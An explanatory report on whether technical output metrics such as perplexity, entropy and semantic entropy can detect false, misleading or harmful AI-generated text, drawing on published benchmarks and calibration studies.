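# Whether technical output metrics can detect harmful or misleading content in AI-generated text

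## What do output metrics measure, and what does judging content require?

An output metric is a number that a program computes from AI-generated text by a fixed rule, without interpreting the text or checking it against the world. Examples are the length of an answer and the probability the model assigned to its own words. A content judgement is an assessment, by a person or another model, of whether the text is true, whether it misleads, and whether it could do harm. Computing a metric usually takes less work than judging content, and nobody can read everything that a widely used model writes. Researchers have therefore tried to use metrics as detectors, which give each output a score that should rise with the chance that the output is false or harmful. How well this can work depends first on what the metrics measure.

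### Probability, perplexity and entropy

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a four-word vocabulary in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The system then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

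These probabilities depend partly on the temperature, a number by which developers can divide the scores before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, although the model itself has not changed.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed from the tokens before it:

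P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Since no factor is larger than 1, the product shrinks as the text grows, and a long answer will look improbable however good it is. To compare texts of different lengths one takes the logarithm of each token's probability, reverses the sign and averages over the tokens. The result is the average negative log-probability. Perplexity is e raised to that power:

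Perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "It is Sydney." If each word and the full stop count as one token, the answer has four tokens. Say their probabilities were 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9. The sequence probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.324. The negative logarithms are 0.105, 0.223, 0.693 and 0.105, their average is about 0.282, and the perplexity is about 1.33. If a second model gives the correct answer, "It is Canberra.", with the same four probabilities, its perplexity is also about 1.33, because perplexity is calculated only from the token probabilities.

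Probability may still be connected to truth. If the training text usually names a country's capital correctly, the correct capital will tend to get a higher probability. But this connection depends on the training text and will hold for some subjects and not others, so someone has to measure it. Jurafsky and Martin note that models learn to produce predictable and coherent text, and that the training algorithms they describe cannot enforce truth.

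Perplexity can also be read as the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), another chapter of the textbook, gives the example of a language whose only words are red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on the text "red red red red blue". If the model instead gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each, its perplexity on the same text is 1.89. So a perplexity of 1.33 means that, on average, each token of the Sydney answer was about as predictable as a choice among 1.33 equally likely options.

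The two colour models give the same text different perplexities because perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Jurafsky and Martin show this on a larger scale with three simple models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. The first ignores context, the second uses the preceding word and the third uses the preceding two. On the same test text from the newspaper, their perplexities were 962, 170 and 109. Perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, because splitting text into tokens differently changes both the probabilities and the number of tokens.

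Low perplexity doesn't mean that a text is well written, either. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to compute the perplexity of 2,786 passages from Wikipedia articles of recognised quality. They then damaged the passages by repeating the last ten tokens of each. Perplexity rose, as it should have, in only 2.4 percent of the passages, and in none when they repeated the tokens three times or more. Deleting the final punctuation mark, which hardly affects a reader, raised the average from 169 to 280. GPT-2 is long out of date and the exact figures would differ today, but repetition lowers perplexity because a phrase that has just occurred is easy to predict.

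Perplexity takes account only of the tokens that the model wrote. Entropy takes in the ones it might have written, and measures how widely the probability is spread over them:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Shannon introduced entropy in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) to measure how much choice a set of probabilities leaves open. It is zero only when one option has all the probability, and for n options it reaches its maximum, log n, when all are equally likely. The four candidates for the next word after "So long and thanks for" have an entropy of about 1.21 in natural logarithms, against a possible maximum of 1.39. This high value doesn't indicate an error, since several of the words would fit. Semantic entropy, a more recent variant, applies the formula to the meanings of several complete answers instead of to single tokens.

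### Shannon, Weaver and the place of meaning

In 1948, Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories published a paper on how to send messages over an imperfect channel. On the first page, Shannon acknowledged that messages often have meaning, but wrote, "These semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." Engineers build a telegraph before anyone knows what people will send over it, so it has to work for every possible message. The design therefore depends on how many possible messages there are and how probable each one is.

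The same paper contains an early demonstration that word statistics can produce plausible English without anyone intending a meaning. Shannon opened a book at random and copied a word, then turned to another page, read until that word appeared again, and copied the word after it. He repeated this with each new word. The result includes "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which Shannon considered not at all unreasonable as English, although it expressed nobody's opinion of an English writer. Today's models take account of thousands of preceding words instead of one and produce far better text, but a probability score still measures which words tend to follow which.

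Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, divided communication into three levels of problem. Level A, the technical problem, is how accurately the symbols are transmitted. Level B, the semantic problem, is how precisely they convey the sender's intended meaning. Level C, the effectiveness problem, is whether the received meaning affects conduct in the desired way, and Weaver observed that "success" and "desired" can be usefully defined there only through value judgements. Shannon's mathematics applies in the first instance to Level A. To show how little it has to do with meaning, Weaver imagined a channel with only two possible messages, the whole King James Bible and the word "Yes". If both are equally likely, the choice between them carries one bit of information.

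Weaver suspected that technical measurements could bear on meaning. In his essay, Shannon's remark makes meaning irrelevant to the engineering but leaves open whether the engineering is relevant to meaning. Weaver thought the levels overlap, and that one might end by finding their separation "really artificial and undesirable". Anyone who builds a detector from token probabilities is assuming a similar overlap.

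None of the levels, though, tests whether a message is true. Level B compares what the receiver understood with what the sender meant, so a lie succeeds completely if the listener understands it perfectly. Effective propaganda succeeds at Level C if the propagandist's wishes set the standard. Judging AI-generated text therefore requires knowing the facts and having some view of whose interests count, as well as understanding what the text means.

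### False, misleading and harmful

The question of whether an output is "bad" covers at least three properties, though people often treat them as one. A text can have any one of them without the others.

Whether a statement is false depends on facts about the world, but a false statement is not always misleading or harmful. If a teacher asks a model for an example of a false sentence and it writes "Paris is the capital of Italy", the sentence deceives no one and does no harm.

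Whether a text is misleading depends on what a reader comes to believe. Suppose someone asks how a cousin did in the village chess tournament, and the model replies that the cousin finished second. If only two people entered, the reply is true but gives the reader a wrong idea of the cousin's chess, because it leaves out the number of entrants and a reader would naturally assume there were more. The mistake has little consequence in this case.

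Whether text is harmful depends on who uses it and for what. A woman's correct home address misleads nobody, and a courier can use it to deliver a parcel, but a violent former partner could use it to find and kill her. The text is the same in both cases, so a fixed rule based only on the text must give both the same score.

In practice, text is often false, misleading and harmful at once. Jurafsky and Martin describe a 2018 study in which participants asked Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant about medical problems and said what they would do based on the replies. Many of the proposed actions would have led to harm or death. Those systems were older than today's language models, but wrong information still has all three properties when someone believes it and acts on it. In the textbook's other examples, the three don't always occur together. A model that flatters its users can distort their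 view of themselves, though much flattery contains no checkable claim. A fraudster may want a model to write a phishing message, where the harm comes from how the fraudster uses the text.

Judging whether a text is false requires the relevant facts, or the source document if the task was to summarise one. Judging whether it is misleading also requires estimating what readers know and will infer. Judging whether it is harmful requires some knowledge of the user, their purpose, and what else they could easily have found. Output metrics use none of this information directly. A metric can still be good at detecting false, misleading or harmful text if it correlates with that property, just as a thermometer can help detect an infection without measuring bacteria. But a metric that correlates with one of these properties may not correlate with the other two.

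### What each metric needs

Metrics differ in what a program must have before it can compute them.

| What the metric needs | Examples | What the number reports |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone | Word count; presence of phrases from a list | Surface features of the wording |
| Token probabilities | Perplexity; entropy at each step | How predictable the wording was for the model |
| Repeated samples | Word similarity between answers; semantic entropy | How far several answers to one question agree |
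| A reference answer | Overlap scores such as ROUGE and BLEU | How many words or phrases the output shares with a stored answer |

Some metrics need two of these things. Semantic entropy, for example, usually uses both token probabilities and samples. These requirements determine who can use a metric and when. A customer of a commercial service may receive only text. Any paying customer can get repeated samples, at several times the cost of one answer. A reference answer exists only if somebody has already answered the question, so overlap scores are useful for testing a model but nearly useless for checking its reply to a new question.

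*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detectors of false or unsupported statements, groups detection methods by the access to the model they require. Black-box methods use the output text, including repeated samples, and gray-box methods also use token probabilities. White-box methods use the network's internal states, so they go beyond output metrics.

Some output metrics also depend partly on judgements of content. One gray-box method prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of the label "False" as the score. That score is a token probability, but it comes from a judgement of content, which may be poor. Methods that compare samples by meaning also need a model to determine whether two answers say the same thing. This requires some interpretation of the text, but it doesn't check any answer against external facts.

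### How to read an AUROC

To test whether a score detects bad outputs, researchers label a set of outputs good or bad and check whether the bad ones score higher. The usual summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad output scores above a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

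If two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a false answer with a true one. The false answer scores higher in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Actual detectors often do worse than this. Li and colleagues ran 16 detection methods on 17 datasets, using labels from another language model, GPT-4o-mini. For answers from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, the average AUROC was 0.661 for black-box methods, 0.665 for gray-box methods and 0.659 for white-box methods. More access to the model made almost no difference to the average, although the best single method, a white-box one, reached 0.755.

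AUROC measures how well a detector's scores rank false answers above true ones, so an AUROC of 0.83 does not mean that 83 percent of alarms are right. Raising an alarm also requires a threshold. Suppose the detector in the small example flags every answer that scores above 0.35. It flags three answers, two of them false, so two in three alarms are right. Now replace each true answer with a hundred true answers that have the same score. The false answer scores higher in 500 of the 600 pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But the detector now flags a hundred true answers along with the two false ones, and fewer than 2 percent of alarms are right. The scores and the threshold are the same, but the base rate, the share of all answers that are false, has fallen from 40 percent to less than 1 percent.

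## Is an improbable answer more likely to be false?

An improbable answer to a short factual question is usually false, because of how developers train language models. In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a vast amount of text, and the training program adjusts it to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. Thousands of documents name the capital of France, so the model learns to give "Paris" a much higher probability than any other answer. If the text never gives an obscure chemist's birthday, the model can learn only that some date should follow. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, each date gets 0.27 percent, and whichever one it picks is almost certainly wrong.

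### Why pretraining ties probability to being right

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 70 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose that on some type of question a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and the only alternative 0.3, but the first answer is right just 60 percent of the time. The average penalty is −(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3), or 0.696. Lowering the first answer's probability to 0.6 cuts the average penalty to 0.673, the lowest possible value.

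In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended this reasoning from single tokens to whole answers grouped by meaning. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty. They assumed, with partial proofs, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. To learn them easily, the model must be able to predict, before writing the first word, how likely it is to give each answer.

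They tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each question they drew 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models (those with only pretraining) were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This held even for models with under a billion parameters, which get many more questions wrong.

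Calibration alone doesn't make probability a good detector. A model that assigns every answer a probability of 60 percent and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities can't separate true answers from false ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. To detect false answers, the probabilities also have to differ between questions.

### One answer in many wordings

Token probabilities don't translate directly into confidence in an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is asked for the capital of France and might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If the model splits its probability evenly between these three phrasings, the one-word answer "Paris" has a probability of one third and a perplexity of 3, even though the model gives no probability to any other city. If a second model always answers in one word and gives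 "Lyon" a probability of 0.5, that wrong answer has a perplexity of 2, so ranking the two answers by perplexity would make the true one look riskier.

Wording can also hide an error. Suppose a model gives "Lyon" a probability of only 0.05. As a one-word answer it has a perplexity of 20, which any sensible threshold would flag. If the model instead writes "The capital of France is Lyon." and gives each of the other six tokens a probability of 0.99, the perplexity falls to about 1.55. "Lyon" is still just as unlikely, but perplexity averages it with six predictable tokens. One remedy is to measure only the tokens that carry the answer, which requires a program that can find them. Another is to use semantic entropy, which does not depend on wording.

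Some questions also have many correct answers. If someone asks for the name of a river, each river's name may be improbable even though any of them would be correct.

### Perplexity's record by task

The OpenHalDet benchmark shows how much these problems matter in practice. Li and colleagues used four main models, all small, open and tuned to follow instructions: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The 17 datasets cover eight kinds of task. To label each answer, GPT-4o-mini received the question, a list of acceptable answers and, where the dataset had them, known wrong answers. It chose between "correct", "hallucination" and "abstention", and the researchers left the abstentions out. For perplexity, the AUROC varied as follows across the four models:

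| Task | Lowest AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and calling a software tool | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Multilingual multiple choice | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| School mathematics | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Question answering (average of eight datasets) | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Answering from retrieved documents | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Writing code | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Applying scientific theorems | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| One-sentence summaries | 0.54 | 0.64 |

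Differences in wording may explain why perplexity works better on tool calls than on summaries. A tool call has a fixed format and often only one correct form, so an improbable token probably reflects uncertainty about the content. A one-sentence summary can be worded in many ways, so an improbable token may just be an unusual word choice. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity also did poorly for one model on the multilingual questions, where the answers are single letters. The labels may also account for some of the weak results on summaries. GPT-4o-mini compared the summaries with stored reference answers, so it may have marked a faithful summary wrong for mentioning something the reference leaves out.

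Results depend as much on the model as on the task. For tool use, the lowest and highest values both come from the Llama family, 0.66 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.83 for the 8-billion one. So an operator can't assume that a result for one model will hold for another.

The lowest figures also make the detectors look somewhat better than they are. Li and colleagues used the test examples to set the direction of the scores, and none of their AUROCs falls below 0.5. If a detector ranked true answers as riskier than false ones, this procedure would reverse the ranking. Someone using the detector on new, unlabelled answers wouldn't know to reverse it.

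Perplexity has the advantage of needing very little computing time. On one graphics processor, scoring up to 100 answers took 4.5 seconds, while most of the methods that draw five extra answers took more than 430 seconds.

### Common misconceptions and rare facts

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people often write things that are false. In one example from GPT-4o-mini's instructions for OpenHalDet, the question is who is the richest person who didn't finish high school. The acceptable answer is Amancio Ortega, the founder of the clothing chain Zara, and the listed wrong answers include Bill Gates. Gates finished school and dropped out of university, but so many texts mention his wealth and his dropping out together that a model can give "Bill Gates" a high probability because it has learned those texts well.

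In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to draw out common false beliefs like this one. In OpenHalDet, perplexity's AUROC for the four main models was between 0.56 and 0.69 on TruthfulQA and between 0.76 and 0.91 on TriviaQA, which contains ordinary trivia questions. For Llama-3.2-3B, the 95 percent confidence interval was 0.81 to 0.85 on TriviaQA but 0.46 to 0.64 on TruthfulQA, where perplexity may have done no better than guessing. Perplexity therefore helped detect this model's errors when it lacked knowledge, but may not have helped when it repeated popular errors.

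Rare facts cause the opposite problem. If the training text mentions the chemist's birthday once, the model may give the right date a probability of 0.1 and spread the rest over other dates. When it writes the right date, a detector will flag a true statement. This can happen even if the model is well calibrated, since about one in ten of the answers it gives a 10 percent probability will be right. A filter that deletes improbable answers will therefore remove true statements about obscure people and places along with the false ones, and those true statements are the ones a reader is least likely to find elsewhere.

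### Confident errors about known facts

A model may also assign high probability to a wrong answer on a question it normally gets right. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, named these errors CHOKE, for "Certain Hallucinations Overriding Known Evidence". Later that year, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, searched for them again with a wider range of prompts.

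Both studies first had to establish what a model knows. HACK tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B on short questions from the datasets TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered each question six times, once by always taking the most probable token and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. HACK counted a fact as known only if all six answers matched the dataset's answer exactly. By this standard, the models knew about 66 percent of the TriviaQA answers and about 31 percent of the Natural Questions answers.

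The researchers then asked the known questions again with different text before them. In the CHOKE study, one prompt imitated a child asking for help with a school project. Another, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a test. HACK added ordinary requests for accurate answers, which human raters found neutral. Between 4 and 14 percent of the known answers turned into errors. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

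HACK tested whether the models really had the knowledge by shifting their internal states, as they answered, in the direction typical of correct answers. This corrected 13 to 21 percent of the errors on known questions, but only 5 to 7 percent of the errors on questions the model had failed all six times. The difference supports the distinction between the two kinds of error, though most errors of both kinds remained.

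Both studies measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. Using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they set the certainty threshold to minimize the total number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. In the CHOKE study, 10 to 40 percent of the errors on known questions were above the threshold. In HACK, 9 to 43 percent were, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

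Any imperfect threshold leaves some errors on the wrong side, so Simhi and colleagues compared prompts to test whether the confident errors were just noise. If they were, different prompts should produce them on different questions. For Llama on Natural Questions, using first-token probability, the sets of confident errors under two prompts overlapped by 26 percent on average, against 5 percent for random sets of errors of the same size. The confident errors thus tend to recur on the same questions, and rephrasing the prompt won't reliably expose them.

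Confident errors on questions the model knows how to answer are still a small part of all errors. Mistral-7B knew 64.6 percent of the TriviaQA answers, got about 4.9 percent of those wrong under the neutral prompts, and made 17.6 percent of these errors with a high first-token probability. These confident errors amount to roughly 0.6 percent of all the questions. The model failed another 31.8 percent of the questions in all six attempts. Neither study counted how many of those failures were also confident, so the total number of confident errors must be higher. HACK also found many correct answers with low certainty on questions the model had answered correctly six times out of six, so a low probability doesn't prove that a model lacks the fact.

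### Training after pretraining

After pretraining, developers tune chat models on examples of good replies and then usually reinforce outputs that human raters prefer or that a program can verify as correct. This reinforcement removes the incentive to be calibrated. Suppose one answer is right 60 percent of the time and the only alternative is right 40 percent of the time. If the model picks the first with probability q, its expected score is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q. Pretraining would have led to a q of 0.6, but reinforcement pushes q toward 1, where the expected score is highest.

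Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, and their results fit this account. The base model and a version tuned only on example replies were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained further on pairs of better and worse replies was clearly miscalibrated.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured how tuning changed calibration in six newer open models, using multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional subjects. It sorted the models' answers into ten bands by probability and compared the average probability in each band with the share of answers that were right. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. The error rose from 0.07 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to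 0.17 in the tuned version in its normal chat format, and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B. The average rise across the six models was 0.158. Tuning accounted for 0.131 of this, and the chat format, which marks who wrote each part of a conversation, accounted for the rest. Accuracy improved by about five percentage points.

The same researchers found a bias affecting detectors that ask a model whether its answer is true. On average, the model gave "true" a probability 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the conversation as its own than when the identical answer appeared as the user's. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

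Reasoning training that rewards correct final answers has a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training raised Qwen3-8B's calibration error on problems from a mathematics competition from 0.312 to 0.362. Developers can counteract this by training for calibration directly. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) introduces a method that adds two reserved tokens to the model, reads its confidence from their relative probability, and penalises any mismatch with actual correctness. The method improved both accuracy and calibration in mathematics and coding. It requires training the model and checking its answers, so it doesn't help a customer who receives the model as it is.

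Overconfidence does not necessarily ruin a detector, however. If tuning raises one answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 and another's from 0.7 to 0.9, both numbers become misleading but their order stays the same, and AUROC depends only on order. All the models in OpenHalDet had gone through instruction tuning, and perplexity still reached an AUROC of 0.91 on TriviaQA for one of them. But a threshold carried over from another version of the model does fail. In the CHOKE study, about 20 percent of the base Mistral model's errors on known questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while for the tuned version about the same share had at least 0.9.

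### Step-by-step reasoning

Many current systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, a technique called chain-of-thought. This makes answers more accurate, but it also changes what the probability of the final answer measures. If the steps lead to "summer", the model gives "summer" a high probability because it fits those steps, even if the steps are wrong.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that wrongly answered "during the summer" when asked when the Earth is closest to the Sun. A detector gave the answer a high risk score. With step-by-step prompting, the model gave the same wrong answer, but the risk score was only average.

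They first measured the effect on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single token. On a set of science questions, step-by-step prompting raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 90.5 to 97.7 percent. The entropy over the answer options fell by about 72 percent, and the AUROC of the answer's probability fell from 0.86 to 0.77. For a DeepSeek model trained for reasoning, accuracy rose from 67 to 88 percent, entropy fell by 93 percent, and AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70. Both models made fewer errors, but the answer's probability was less useful for telling the remaining errors from correct answers.

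The main experiment compared eight detectors with and without step-by-step prompting, on three question-answering datasets and one of news summaries. With the prompting, AUROC fell in 440 of 768 comparisons, or 57 percent. For perplexity alone, it fell in 64 of 96, but that result depended heavily on how the researchers decided which answers were correct. Perplexity's AUROC fell in 41 of 48 comparisons when they compared the wording of each answer with a stored answer, but in only 23 of 48 when they compared meanings, which is about what chance would produce. The multiple-choice results are stronger evidence, because the correct option leaves no room for different wordings.

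Models can also be underconfident when they reason before answering. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even though it often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples. Their theory allows for this, because a model can't predict which answer it will reach before it has worked through the problem.

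Long reasoning can also fail while the model appears certain. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a small model that began a problem correctly, then repeated itself until it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens without giving a final answer. Every token in the second half of the output had an above-average probability. Repetition raised the probabilities, as it did in Wang and colleagues' damaged Wikipedia passages.

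Signs of an error may appear before the final answer. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) proposes computing token-level uncertainty over successively longer stretches of a single chain of reasoning to find a "commitment point", where the model settles on one line of reasoning and uncertainty best predicts failure. That suggests scoring the steps as well as the conclusion, although the method needs access to token probabilities and does not work where the model fails very rarely or nearly always.

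### When to act on a low probability

Low likelihood is a useful warning when answers are short and direct, there is essentially one correct answer, and most errors come from facts the model hasn't learned. Users should label a sample of the model's own answers on the same subject, set the threshold on that sample, and repeat both steps whenever the model or the prompt changes. Since many improbable answers are true, a warning is a better reason to check an answer than to delete it.

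How much reassurance an unflagged answer gives depends on the kind of errors the model makes. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are false, and the detector flags 180 of the 900 true ones. If the errors are mostly guesses, the detector might also flag 70 of the 100 false answers. That leaves 750 unflagged answers, 30 of them false, so the risk of error in an unflagged answer is 4 percent, compared with 10 percent for all answers. If the errors are popular misconceptions, the detector might flag false answers no more often than true ones, or 20 of the 100. Then 80 of the 800 unflagged answers are false, and the risk is still 10 percent.

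## Does disagreement between repeated answers reveal an error?

If a model is guessing, it will often give a different answer when asked again. Someone who asks it ten times for an obscure chemist's birthday may get ten different dates, at least nine of them wrong. Disagreement between repeated answers can therefore point to an error. A program can measure this disagreement without being given the right answer, as long as it compares the answers' meanings rather than their wording.

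### How semantic entropy works

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known method of this kind, which has three steps.

1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that if either is true the other must be true as well. The question counts as context, which makes "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" equivalent replies to a question about the French capital.
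3. A program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group, scales the totals so that they sum to 1, and computes the entropy over the groups.

SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

Here P(c) is the share of the probability that falls on meaning c. When token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can replace it. Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers Canberra six times, Sydney three times and Melbourne once. The shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the semantic entropy, which is about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy in natural logarithms). If the model answers Sydney all ten times, there is one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is zero. The entropy would also be zero if it gave the correct answer, Canberra, all ten times.

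Agreement measures how consistently a model gives the same answer. Whether it also reveals errors depends on where the errors come from. Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They say the method does not cover misconceptions learned from the training data or systematic failures of reasoning.

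The program can also group answers incorrectly. In one of the paper's examples, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and others only as 1998. Because the year alone doesn't entail the full date, the program put the answers in separate groups and reported uncertainty even though the answers didn't conflict.

### The early results

A year earlier, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had applied the same reasoning to whole paragraphs. Their method generates 20 more versions of a text and compares each sentence of the original with all of them. In the most accurate variant, a language model classifies whether each version supports the sentence, and the score is the share of versions that do not support it. On 238 short biographies by GPT-3, the scores for whole passages correlated at 0.78 with human accuracy ratings, compared with 0.57 for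 the average token probability.

Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 versions with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. The correlation rose to 0.86, so a source worked better than the model's own samples, although the samples were a good substitute.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and simple mathematics. Its AUROC averaged 0.79 across the 30 combinations, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed over wordings. The models date from 2023, and the researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. Later results have been lower. In OpenHalDet, for example, black-box methods averaged 0.66 on a small Llama model.

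### Errors that repeat every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that this approach misses. They took each model's most probable answer to a question and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error if the answers varied.

They then tested detectors on two sets of answers, one mixing correct answers with self-consistent errors and the other mixing correct answers with inconsistent errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions from the SciQ dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The AUROC fell below 0.5 because some correct answers varied from sample to sample while the self-consistent errors hardly did, so the correct answers tended to get higher risk scores. Across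 four models and two datasets, the AUROC on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

This failure follows almost by definition, since the researchers picked these errors because the repeated answers agreed. It is more informative that detectors that don't compare samples also did worse on these errors. On the same Llama answers, the AUROC of the average token probability fell from 0.82 on inconsistent errors to 0.63 on self-consistent ones. The AUROC of the model's own verdict on whether its answer was true fell from 0.76 to 0.63, and even that of a classifier trained on the network's internal states fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

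The share of errors that repeat varies. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave identical text in all ten samples for about 12 percent of its hallucinations on a set of reading questions. Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. For example, if a small model made 300 inconsistent and 50 self-consistent errors on a test, and a large one made 100 and 50, semantic entropy would miss a seventh of the small model's errors and a third of the large model's.

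Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know how often it is wrong when nearly all the samples agree. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people on a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77 percent of cases. The common answer was wrong in 48 percent of these high-agreement cases. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini agreed with itself less often and was wrong in 36 percent of its high-agreement cases, although the two models were about equally accurate overall. Some of the dataset's reference answers appear to be faulty, so the true error rates may be a little lower.

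Part of this agreement was unrelated to the content of the answers. Ding shuffled the options in 48 questions. GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content under all three orders for only 56 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for 35 percent. When a model gives the same letter fifty times, the agreement can partly reflect a preference for a position on the list. Shuffling the options between samples is a simple way to detect this.

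### Training and context that narrow the answers

Training on pairs of better and worse replies can make a model give similar answers each time it is asked the same question. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers per question and counted the questions on which all ten fell into one group. This happened on 1.0 percent of questions for the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5 percent for the tuned version. Other tuned models ranged from 0.5 to 5.5 percent, so the effect depends heavily on how developers train the model.

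Semantic entropy is zero whenever all the answers to a question are grouped as having the same meaning, so its AUROC among such questions is exactly 0.5. In Liu's largest test, 40 percent of the 790 TruthfulQA questions were like this. Token-level entropy still had an AUROC of 0.60 on them, which is weak but better than chance. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 only reduced the share to 38 percent. The grouping rule mattered much more. A rule based on shared word pairs gave the 40 percent figure, while one based on numerical representations of meaning gave 79 percent.

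*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* proposes training a model to give varied answers when it is uncertain, so that its repeated answers disagree when it is guessing. This only helps people who can retrain the model.

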